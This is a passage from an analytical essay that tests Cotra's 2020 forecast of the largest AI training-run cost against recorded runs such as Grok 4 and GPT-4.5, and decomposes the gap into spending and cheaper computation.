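The shortfall can also be expressed as a delay. Before 2025 the interpolated path grows by a factor of 1.88 a year, and at that rate going from $395 million to $1 billion takes:

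ln(1,000 ÷ 395) ÷ ln(1.88) ≈ 1.5 years

The projected path passed $395 million, the cost of Grok 4, in July 2024. xAI released Grok 4 a year later, in July 2025, when the path stood at about $730 million. Grok 4 still had the highest recorded cost at the end of 2025, so the record was then about 18 months behind the path.

Cotra herself described spending before 2025 as doubling about every six months. That rate gives a year-end delay of only eight months, because faster growth covers the same gap sooner. The slower rate is the better choice because it fits the $80 million she expected by the end of 2021. It is also unclear whether "2025" means the start or the end of the year. If the $1 billion belongs at the start, Grok 4 was about 19 months late, not 12.

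### Amortised or rental cost

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's cost at $490 million by either measure, but the choice of measure makes a large difference for 2023. In 2020 dollars, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost is only about $25 million, or 9% of the projected cost, and GPT-4's is $34 million, or 12%.

The two measures therefore give opposite trends. The record cost rises from about a tenth of the projected path in 2023 to 40% in 2025 when measured by amortised costs, but falls from 58% to 40% when measured by rental costs. Much of the difference comes from Gemini Ultra's TPUs, which were cheap for Google to own and expensive for anyone else to rent. Mixing the measures is worse than using either one, because comparing an amortised figure for 2023 with a rental figure for 2026 would show costs growing much faster than they did.

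The choice of rental price matters more for 2025. At the $4.40 per GPU-hour implied by the Grok 2 estimate in Tom's Hardware, Grok 4 would have cost $1.08 billion, or 87% of the path after inflation. At the $5.50 implied by Stanford's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, its cost would have been 9% above the path. Both prices are too high for 2025, though, when a one-year H100 contract cost as little as $1.70 an hour.

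Large developers paid only a third to a half of the rental price in Cotra's report. If $2 an hour is a big company's price, Grok 4 would cost roughly $800 million to $1.2 billion in her original units, which is close to the path. But she justified the $1 billion by the cash that companies had available, and a company pays for a run at the price it negotiates. The 40% figure is therefore the better measure of what developers spent, though it makes the forecast look somewhat less accurate than it was.

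The amortised figure could also be too high. If an H100 stays useful for four years instead of two and a half, Grok 4's cost falls to $320 million, which is 26% of the projected cost.

### The final run or the whole project

Denain and Wu give a share of roughly 10% for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, which implies a multiple of ten. Multiplying the cost of Grok 4's final run by ten gives $4.9 billion, or about $4 billion in 2020 dollars. That is four times the projected $1 billion, so an analyst who compared the two numbers would conclude that spending had far exceeded the projection.

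Any multiple above about 2.5 puts the total above the projected path. With the median of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues use for a project's computation, the total is 87% of the projected path, and with their upper value of 4 it is 158%.

But the $1 billion is for the final run alone. The projection for a whole project in 2025 is $2 billion to $10 billion, and the $4 billion estimate is well inside that range. If the project cost 4 times as much as the final run, as in MiniMax's accounts, the total would be $1.6 billion, slightly below the range. The projection is too high for the run but looks about right for the project, because OpenAI's multiple is at the top of the range of 2 to 10 that Cotra expected.

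This is a loose comparison, because the tenfold ratio describes OpenAI's spending on many models, and xAI may have spent proportionally less on experiments.

### The date of training or of release

Counting runs by release date changes the result for 2024 more than for any other year. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 but released it in February 2025, so it moves to 2025, when Grok 4 cost more. The most expensive run for 2024 at comparable H100 prices is then Llama 3.1 405B, which cost $62 million at $2 an hour, or $51 million in 2020 dollars. This lowers the ratio for 2024 from 60% to 10%.

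This is less pronounced if each year is measured by the most expensive run to date. Gemini Ultra would then still hold the record at the end of 2024, at 31% of the projected path. Voronoi's *Charted*, a popular graphic of training costs for 2023 and 2024, ranks Gemini Ultra first, at $192 million. But by the end of 2024, OpenAI had already finished a run that cost about twice as much.

The results for 2023 and 2025 don't change if models are dated by the end of training instead of release, because Google and xAI appear to have finished training Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 in the same years they released them. GPT-4 moves to 2022, because OpenAI finished training it that August. Its rental cost of $78 million is about $69 million in 2020 dollars, or 46% of the roughly $150 million projected for the end of 2022.

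While the projected path is rising, dating a run by its release instead of its training makes its cost look lower relative to the path. If the path grows 1.88 times a year, a six-month gap between training and release lowers the ratio of recorded to projected cost by about a quarter.

### Runs that outsiders can't price

The record includes only runs whose cost someone outside the company could estimate. Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only publicly announced models whose computation it can work out, and it describes these as a subset of all AI models. Poleg, who charts the running record from Epoch AI's costs, warns that the record may change as Epoch AI adds estimates.

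Missing runs can only make the recorded maximum too low, and they are likely to be large. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models of 2025 were the least transparent, and that 80 of the year's 95 notable models were released without their training code. Grok 4 heads the 2025 list partly because xAI and Musk talked about their chips and how much they had scaled up training. Google said much less, and none of its largest models from that year has a public cost estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but labels the figure "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

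Gaps like this can make costs seem to jump more sharply than they did. In Epoch AI's list of amortised costs, the last two entries for 2024 are Llama 3.1 405B at $50 million and Grok 2 at $30 million. The next is Grok 4 at $500 million, so costs seem to have risen tenfold in a year. The list omits GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which cost around $400 million each and would fill most of the gap.

The true record reached the projected path in 2025 only if some company secretly completed a run costing about $1.24 billion in 2025 dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would have used 620 million GPU-hours, two and a half times Grok 4's total. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have supplied those hours in about 15 days if it had done nothing else, so a chip shortage doesn't rule out such a run. A better argument against it is that OpenAI had just chosen a much smaller run for GPT-5.

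There is also an upward bias, because the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If three runs cost the same and their estimates had independent errors as large as GPT-4.5's, the highest estimate would typically be about 50% above the true cost. The estimates for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are closer together than such errors would suggest, and Grok 4's hours are more likely to be too low than too high, so the effect on the 2025 figure is probably smaller. The bias could be serious for 2026, because that year's record is based on one newspaper figure and Anthropic has said that public estimates of its training computation were typically too high.

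On balance, the recorded costs are probably somewhat too low, and more so in later years, because companies have disclosed less over time. If so, actual costs have also grown faster than recorded costs.

### How fast costs have grown

The projected path grows by a factor of 1.88 a year up to 2025 and 1.41 a year afterwards. Measured costs grew faster than both rates. Cottier and colleagues estimate, in their revised figures, that amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and rental cost by 2.5 (90% interval 2.1 to 3.1). Their data end in 2023, but Epoch AI still gives a factor of 2.4 a year in its list that runs to Grok 4.

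Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a higher rate of cost growth, 3.5 times a year, probably for a different group of models. The 2.4 figure covers large models of all kinds since 2016, whereas the dashboard's figure for growth in computation, fivefold a year, covers frontier language models since 2020. The 3.5 rate is also close to the cost growth that a fivefold yearly increase in computation would produce after allowing for cheaper chips.

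Costs grew unevenly among the record-holders. Epoch AI lists amortised costs, in 2023 dollars, of $4 million for OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that plays the video game Dota 2, $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for Grok 4. Costs rose by a factor of 2.0 a year from OpenAI Five to GPT-4 and 3.0 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 2.4 a year over the whole period. These rates are approximate because Epoch AI rounds each cost to one significant digit.

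Costs grew this fast but stayed below the path because they started far below the $80 million that Cotra had expected by the end of 2021. The most expensive models Epoch AI lists up to then are OpenAI Five and Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, at $4 million each. Doubling that to approximate a rental price and adjusting for inflation gives about $7 million, less than a tenth of Cotra's figure. The cost of GPT-4 closed most of the gap within a year.

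Since then, recorded costs and the projected path have risen at about the same rate. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, the path rises 5.0-fold and the best estimates of recorded costs rise 5.3-fold.

Growth since Grok 4 is much less certain. Seventeen months passed between its release and December 2026, and the record would now stand at a different level under each of the rates above:

| Yearly growth since Grok 4 | Implied record in December 2026 |
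|---|---|
| None | $490 million |
| 1.41 times (the 2020 path) | $0.8 billion |
| 2.4 times (Cottier and colleagues) | $1.7 billion |
| 3.5 times (*Trends in AI*) | $2.9 billion |

The best guess of $1.1 billion implies growth of about 1.8 times a year, faster than the projected path but slower than the earlier trend. But the range of $500 million to $2.4 billion is consistent with anything from almost no growth to a tripling each year, which excludes only the fastest of the four rates. If the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is wrong and Grok 4 is still the most expensive run, the gap has widened, and Grok 4's cost is only 28% of the 2026 projection.

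If the record cost resumed growing by a factor of 2.4 a year while the projected path grew by a factor of 1.41, a record at 61% of the path would catch up around the end of 2027. A record at Grok 4's 28% would catch up in the middle of 2029.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective calls Cotra's forecast of companies' willingness to spend "pretty close". It compares yearly growth rates in spending on chips and data centres, so it doesn't assess the cost of any single run. The projected costs were too high even where the projected growth rate was about right.

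### Forecasts made before 2023

The closest of the earlier forecasts was Cotra's conservative one for 2025:

| Forecast | Applies to | Amount | Record in 2020 dollars | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, conservative | 2025 | $300 million | $395 million | 1.3 times too low |
| Cotra, best guess | 2025 | $1 billion | $395 million | 2.5 times too high |
| Superforecasters, median high figure | end of 2024 | $70 million | $320 million | 4.6 times too low |
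| Superforecasters, median | end of 2024 | $35 million | $320 million | 9 times too low |
| CSET, extrapolated trend | 2026 | over $20 trillion | $860 million | over 20,000 times too high |

When Hadshar compared the first four in July 2023, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low, but it wasn't yet clear whether Cotra's would be further off in the other direction. Cotra's turned out to be closer, unless Grok 4's true cost was less than about a third of the estimate. If we counted only models released by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median would be less far off, but still nearly five times too low.

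OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, halfway through the superforecasters' tournament, at a rental cost of about $78 million. A run above their high figure for the end of 2024 therefore probably existed before they submitted their final answers, but OpenAI had not announced it. One team wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. Cotra's warning that the most expensive run at any time is likely to be unreleased was correct in this case, and heeding it would have improved their forecast more than any refinement of the public trend.

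One argument for low forecasts has held up better. A team suggested that developers would avoid runs longer than a few months, which might limit how much they could spend on one. The largest runs do seem to last only three to four months, but developers have spent more by adding chips. The team had mentioned the number of chips as another possible limit.

The last row is a warning that the growth in computation could not continue at the same rate. *AI and Compute* (2022), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extended the rapid growth that OpenAI had reported in 2018. If the price of computation stayed the same, by June 2026 a cutting-edge model would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, that would happen only five months later. Cotra extrapolated from the same period of growth, but she assumed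 a slower rate and changed to a two-year doubling once runs reached $1 billion, so her error was a factor of 2.5.

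## How much of the gap is spending and how much is cheaper computation

Cotra's projection for 2025 was 2.5 times too high for the cost of the largest training run, but it may have been slightly too low for the amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the $1 billion Cotra projected would have bought only 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices in the 2020 projection. xAI seems to have got more computation for less money than Cotra projected.

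A simple identity connects the two comparisons:

FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar

It holds for both the projected run and the actual one. Dividing the actual figures by the projected ones gives:

FLOP ratio = spending ratio × price-performance ratio

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each part contributes. Base-2 logarithms are convenient because each unit is a doubling.

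Both ratios need to be in 2020 dollars. Adjusting the cost for inflation but leaving the FLOP per dollar at 2025 prices makes the total 24% off.

### Grok 4

Grok 4's estimated cost is about $395 million in 2020 dollars. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by that sum gives 1.27 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, compared with Cotra's 4 × 10^17. The ratios are therefore:

1.25 = 0.40 × 3.2

Spending contributes −1.34 doublings to the gap and price-performance contributes +1.66, for a total of +0.32. Percentage shares would be meaningless because the two have opposite signs.

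The total depends on a FLOP count that matches the estimated GPU-hours only if utilisation was 57%. At 35%, the same hours give about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The spending ratio stays the same, but the price-performance ratio falls to 1.9 and the total to 0.77, which would make Grok 4 smaller than the projected run instead of larger.

There are other ways to resolve the mismatch:

| Assumption | FLOP | Cost in 2020 dollars | Spending ratio | Price-performance ratio | FLOP ratio |
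|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | 5.0 × 10^26 | $395 million | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 35% utilisation, same hours | 3.1 × 10^26 | $395 million | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.77 |
| 35% utilisation, 400 million hours | 5.0 × 10^26 | $645 million | 0.65 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| Epoch AI's estimates, at $3 an hour | 5.0 × 10^26 | $595 million | 0.60 | 2.1 | 1.25 |

In every row, spending was below the projected path and price-performance was above it. The size of each effect is much less certain, and so is whether they add up to a positive or negative total.

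The last row shows that a mistake in the hourly price doesn't affect the FLOP ratio, because a higher price raises the cost and lowers the FLOP per dollar by the same factor. Using too low a price could therefore explain part of the apparent offset between low spending and cheap computation. But the price would have to be about $6.30 an hour to eliminate the price-performance advantage in the first row, which is far too high for a large customer in 2025.

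Cotra's 2020 projection started from AlphaStar, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Reaching the projected 4 × 10^26 FLOP for $1 billion required a thousandfold increase in spending and a threefold increase in FLOP per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 86% of that growth and cheaper computation for 14%. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, the actual shares were 72% and 28%, or 77% and 23% assuming 35% utilisation. Cotra was right that developers would get most of the additional computation by spending more, but cheaper computation contributed about twice the projected share.

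In 2022 she raised her forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Grok 4's training run achieved only a third of that, or a fifth if utilisation was 35%. Her original forecast was therefore at least as accurate as the revised one, and considerably more accurate if utilisation was 35%.

The superforecasters did better on the price of computation than on spending. Hadshar converts their median forecast for the end of 2024 to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 7.8 × 10^17 for Grok 4 at 35% utilisation. However, the tournament asked about the lowest price of a widely used processor, not the cost of a training run.

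### Llama 3.1 405B: the same run above or below the projection

The amount of work in Llama 3.1 405B's run is hardly in doubt, but its price-performance can still come out on either side of the 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar projected for 2024, depending on the cost estimate:

| Cost estimate | Cost in 2020 dollars | FLOP per dollar | Price-performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 million (rental at $2 an hour) | $51 million | 7.4 × 10^17 | 2.5 |
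| $170 million (Stanford HAI) | $140 million | 2.7 × 10^17 | 0.9 |

The ratio is 1 at a price just under $5 per GPU-hour. Computation was about 10% more expensive than Cotra projected if we use Stanford HAI's estimate, and 60% cheaper if we use the $2 price.

The lower estimate is closer to Meta's own cost, and the higher one is closer to Cotra's method, since she started from a public rental price. At cloud companies' public rates, computation in 2024 cost about what she projected. For developers who owned their chips or could negotiate a discount, it cost much less.

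Llama 3.1 405B's FLOP ratio is 0.24 whichever cost is used. This doesn't test the projected size of the largest run, because OpenAI probably finished a much larger run, GPT-4.5, in the same year.

### The other record-size runs

The same calculation for the costliest known run of each year, with GPT-4 added for 2022, gives:

| Run | Year completed | Spending ratio | Price-performance ratio | FLOP ratio |
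|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2024 | 0.60 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The 2024 jump in price-performance is probably overstated. GPT-4.5's FLOP and GPU-hour figures are mismatched in the same way as Grok 4's, because 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 185 million GPU-hours implies 61% utilisation. At 35% utilisation, its price-performance ratio falls to 2.4 and its FLOP ratio to 1.4.

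Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-4 gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. FLOP per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the two runs (about 37% a year) if Grok 4's chips ran at 35% utilisation, and fourfold (about 62% a year) if they ran at 57%. The slower rate is close to the measured improvement in hardware. This is weak evidence because the comparison also depends on the prices assumed for the two runs, and because xAI may have used 8-bit numbers.

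The price-performance ratio for GPT-6 Astra is no evidence of what OpenAI paid for computation. The cost estimate was calculated from a newspaper's FLOP figure by assuming $2 per H100-hour, 35% utilisation and a midpoint between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so dividing the FLOP by that cost only gives back those assumptions.

The projected FLOP per dollar rises by 32% a year, so a developer who keeps using the same chip at the same price loses any lead over the projection. An H100 at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation delivers 1.9 times the FLOP per dollar projected for 2025, but only 1.5 times that projected for 2026.

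### Where the cheaper computation came from

FLOP per dollar depends on a chip's speed, its utilisation, the precision of the numbers it works with and the price of an hour. Cotra based her starting value on a V100 rented for $1 an hour at about one-third utilisation. The V100's 16-bit peak is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, which allows a direct comparison with Grok 4's H100s:

| | V100, 2020 | H100, 2025 | Effect on FLOP per dollar |
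|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, FLOP per second | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 7.9 times higher |
| Utilisation | 33% | 35% | 1.05 times higher |
| Price per hour, 2020 dollars | $1.00 | $1.61 | 1.6 times lower |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.5 × 10^17 | 7.8 × 10^17 | 5.2 times higher |

Faster chips account for more than the whole improvement, because higher hourly prices offset part of the gain and utilisation hardly changed. If xAI used 8-bit numbers, the lower precision would explain how Grok 4 could have reached an even higher figure of 1.27 × 10^18.

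Grok 4's training got about 1.9 times as many FLOP per dollar as Cotra's model projected. A factor of 1.5 comes from the starting value, which is 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for the V100, compared with the 10^17 that the model implies for 2020. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from faster improvement, since FLOP per dollar grew 5.2-fold in five years instead of the projected fourfold.

**Chip speed.** Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year, driven by more transistors per chip, other manufacturing advances and designs specialised for AI. Speed grew faster from the V100 to the H100, at nearly 50% a year between their release dates. Developers of the largest models buy the leading chips, so a trend across all machine learning hardware may understate their gains.

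Hardware speed per dollar has improved at about the same rate as speed itself. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 35% a year, with an interval of 25% to 47%. Cotra projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which corresponds to 32% a year. Her figure falls between two from an older Epoch AI analysis, which found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs typically used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each period. Her projected rate of hardware improvement was therefore nearly right, and her error was mainly in how much computation a dollar already bought.

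These rates are hard to apply directly to training costs for two reasons. Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, which leaves out electricity and the network between servers. It also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas adjusting the 2020 path requires a general price index, so the resulting rates aren't exactly comparable.

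The usual price-performance charts leave out the gains from lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed and purchase prices, but notes that developers generally train with faster, lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 is a little over four times as fast as a V100 at 32-bit arithmetic, but nearly eight times as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic that matters for most training.

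Another comparison accounts for precision by counting bit-operations instead of ordinary operations. On this measure, Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. If the two chips are nine years apart, that is an improvement of about 49% a year. This rate comes from two selected chips, but it suggests that a series based on a single number format can miss much of the improvement.

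Cotra had expected specialised designs to help. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises how she thought FLOP per dollar might rise 144-fold over about 20 years:

- More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3.
- Chips designed for deep learning, with features such as low-precision arithmetic and faster connections, would contribute a factor of 6.
- As chip designs changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread research costs over longer production runs (a factor of 2), and buyers could spread the purchase price over more years (another 2).
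- Larger production volumes, specialisation and more intense optimisation would contribute a final factor of 2.

The first two items make chips better and together contribute a factor of 18, while the rest make them cheaper, for a factor of 8. So far, nearly all of the gain has come from better chips. The GB300 has a 37-fold advantage over the P100 even though each chip costs much more. The second half of her argument depends on chip design settling down, which hasn't happened yet, so this doesn't refute it.

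Utilisation has barely changed from the one-third that Cotra assumed in 2020, and greater use of reinforcement learning may since have lowered it. Her 2022 revision allowed for 50%, which is one reason it overshot.

Rental prices can change FLOP per dollar faster than new chips do. According to IntuitionLabs, SemiAnalysis data show H100 contract prices falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, so a dollar bought 2.3 times as much computation on the same chip. At $6.62 an hour and 35% utilisation, an H100 delivered about 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP per 2020 dollar, almost exactly what Cotra projected for 2023. Much of the later advantage over her projection appeared when the H100 shortage eased.

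H100 rental prices rose again in 2026. The one-year contract price reported by SemiAnalysis went from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months, which cut the FLOP per dollar of a newly rented H100 by 28%, while the projected FLOP per dollar rose by about 12%. At $2.35 an hour, 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, an H100 provides only 1.3 times the FLOP per dollar projected for 2026.

Newer chips don't necessarily restore the lead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks advertised prices for 17 GPU models at 75 companies and sorts the chips into fixed groups by age:

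| Group | Median price, October 2024 | Median price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and A100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

At the November median prices, a chip in the newest group has to do 3.4 times as much work per hour as one in the middle group to be equally good value. NVIDIA's B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so it would fall short on 16-bit training, but it can make up the difference with lower-precision arithmetic.

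These are median prices for whatever chips the companies listed each month, so they don't track the price of a fixed set of chips. Two chips in the newest group, the B300 and the RTX 5090, weren't yet on sale in October 2024, which probably explains part of the increase. The index is a better guide to the direction of the market than to the cost of a record-size run.

### Crox's assessment of the growth rates

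Another way to test the forecast is to compare yearly growth rates instead of the figures for one run. John Crox did this in 2025 for Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Crox's comparison to explain what went wrong with the biological anchors report.

Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computation, but left out the growing length of training runs. With all three factors combined, actual computation grew 3.6-fold a year. Alexander considers algorithmic progress the forecast's largest error, but better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result without changing the price of a FLOP.

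Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and that training runs get 1.4 times as long each year. Dividing the 3.6-fold annual growth by both factors leaves spending growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Davidson's original settings also imply that spending on computation for training grows about 1.9-fold a year, which explains why Alexander calls the forecast close.

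Whether Cotra underestimated the growth in computation depends on the years considered. Growth in her model slows to 1.87-fold a year after 2025, about half of 3.6. But Crox's comparison uses data from 2020 to 2025, and she projected much faster growth for those years. Going from AlphaStar to 4 × 10^26 FLOP in five years requires fivefold growth a year, or 3.3-fold to 4.3-fold if the largest unreleased run in 2020 was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, as she guessed. She therefore didn't underestimate the growth before 2025.

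The slower period has just begun. Record training compute grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, at a reported total of nearly 10^27 by December 2026. That is much closer to 1.87 than to 3.6, but the estimate relies on the New York Times figure.

Epoch AI directly measured growth of about fivefold a year for frontier language models, which is faster than the product of the three factors. The difference may come from lower precision, higher utilisation in the early years, or measuring a different set of models. Multiplying 3.6 by the 1.4 for longer runs happens to give five, but this would count run length twice.

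### Why run length isn't a separate factor in the cost of a run

Whether run length needs its own term depends on what "spending" means. Alexander defines it as money for chips and data centres. A developer who owns a cluster can train a larger model without buying anything, simply by letting the run continue for longer. The calculation is then:

FLOP = dollars of hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run in seconds

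with the second term adjusted for utilisation. Leaving out the length would miss a real source of growth.

The cost of a run already includes its length, because a developer pays for each hour of each chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s worth $4 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 33-day run costs about $160 million. A 99-day run costs about $480 million and uses three times the FLOP. A calculation that counts the value of the chips as spending keeps it at $4 billion and triples the run length, while one that counts the cost of the run triples spending and changes no other term. An analyst who tripled the cost and then tripled the result for the extra time would wrongly get nine times the FLOP.

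Cotra's inputs are the cost of the most expensive run and the FLOP per dollar of rented computation. Her projection therefore accounts for longer runs, although she didn't forecast them separately. Alexander's criticism on this point applies to a model based on hardware spending rather than to hers.

Hardware spending and cost per run also grow at different rates. If hardware spending grows 1.9-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the cost of a run grows about 2.7-fold a year, well within the 2.1 to 3.1 range that Cottier and colleagues found for rental costs up to 2023. A forecast can therefore be close on growth in hardware spending but too low on growth in cost per run.

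Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. It calculated the 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length from 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by computation when it came out. At that rate, and with total computation growing fivefold a year, longer runs would account for only about a fifth of the growth since 2020.

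The record-size runs show little sign of this trend after GPT-4. If runs had kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, starting from GPT-4's 95 days in 2022, they would have reached about 220 days by early 2025. By the best estimates, the longest of these runs was GPT-4.5's, at 122 days. Developers have instead increased GPU-hours by using more chips.

There is also an economic limit on length. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and has to settle on its chips and methods at the start. Starting earlier gives more training time but commits the developer to older technology. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years achieves an amount proportional to:

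*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, *g* is ln(1.35 × 3), or 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). If only hardware improved, the best length would be more than three years, so the limit comes mostly from algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI expected runs to reach the limit on their length in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029, based on the trend across all 38 models. Total computation might then grow more slowly, unless developers add chips faster or spread runs over more clusters. The record-size runs are well below the limit, so they could still get longer. Longer runs would cost proportionally more, which would appear in this comparison as higher spending.

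### Offsetting errors

Alexander's retrospective partly defends Cotra, arguing that most of her inputs were good and that one bad one moved the final date by decades. Critics of such defences object that a model built by multiplying uncertain guesses can look accurate because the errors happen to offset each other. The decomposition gives this objection some support. Cotra's spending input for 2025 was 1.3 doublings too high, and her price-performance input was 1.7 doublings too low. Independent errors of that size would typically leave the total wrong by a factor of about four, but the projected 4 × 10^26 FLOP was within about 30% of Grok 4 on either FLOP count.

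The errors in projected spending and computation price offset each other partly because Cotra used a public rental price, which was higher than what large developers paid for the same computation. If they had paid the rental price, their recorded costs would have been closer to her projected spending. But chip speed also improved more than she projected, and spending fell short for other reasons. An accurate FLOP forecast for 2025 is therefore only limited evidence that the same inputs will work for later years.

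Alexander discusses two older criticisms of the price input. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would continue. Up to 2025, the price of computation did fall at about the rate Cotra assumed, with specialised designs and lower precision adding to the gains from transistors. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had treated the halving time of the price as a single fixed number instead of a range that could change over time. The record supports Hobbhahn more clearly, since the price of an H100-hour more than halved after 2023 and then rose by over a third within five months.

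A different objection is that the growth of training runs no longer explains progress as well as it did in 2020. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer than on a larger training run. Some of that extra computation happens when customers use the model, so it isn't part of any training run. This weakens the link between the size of the largest run and the abilities of the best model, but it doesn't change the comparison of spending and price-performance.
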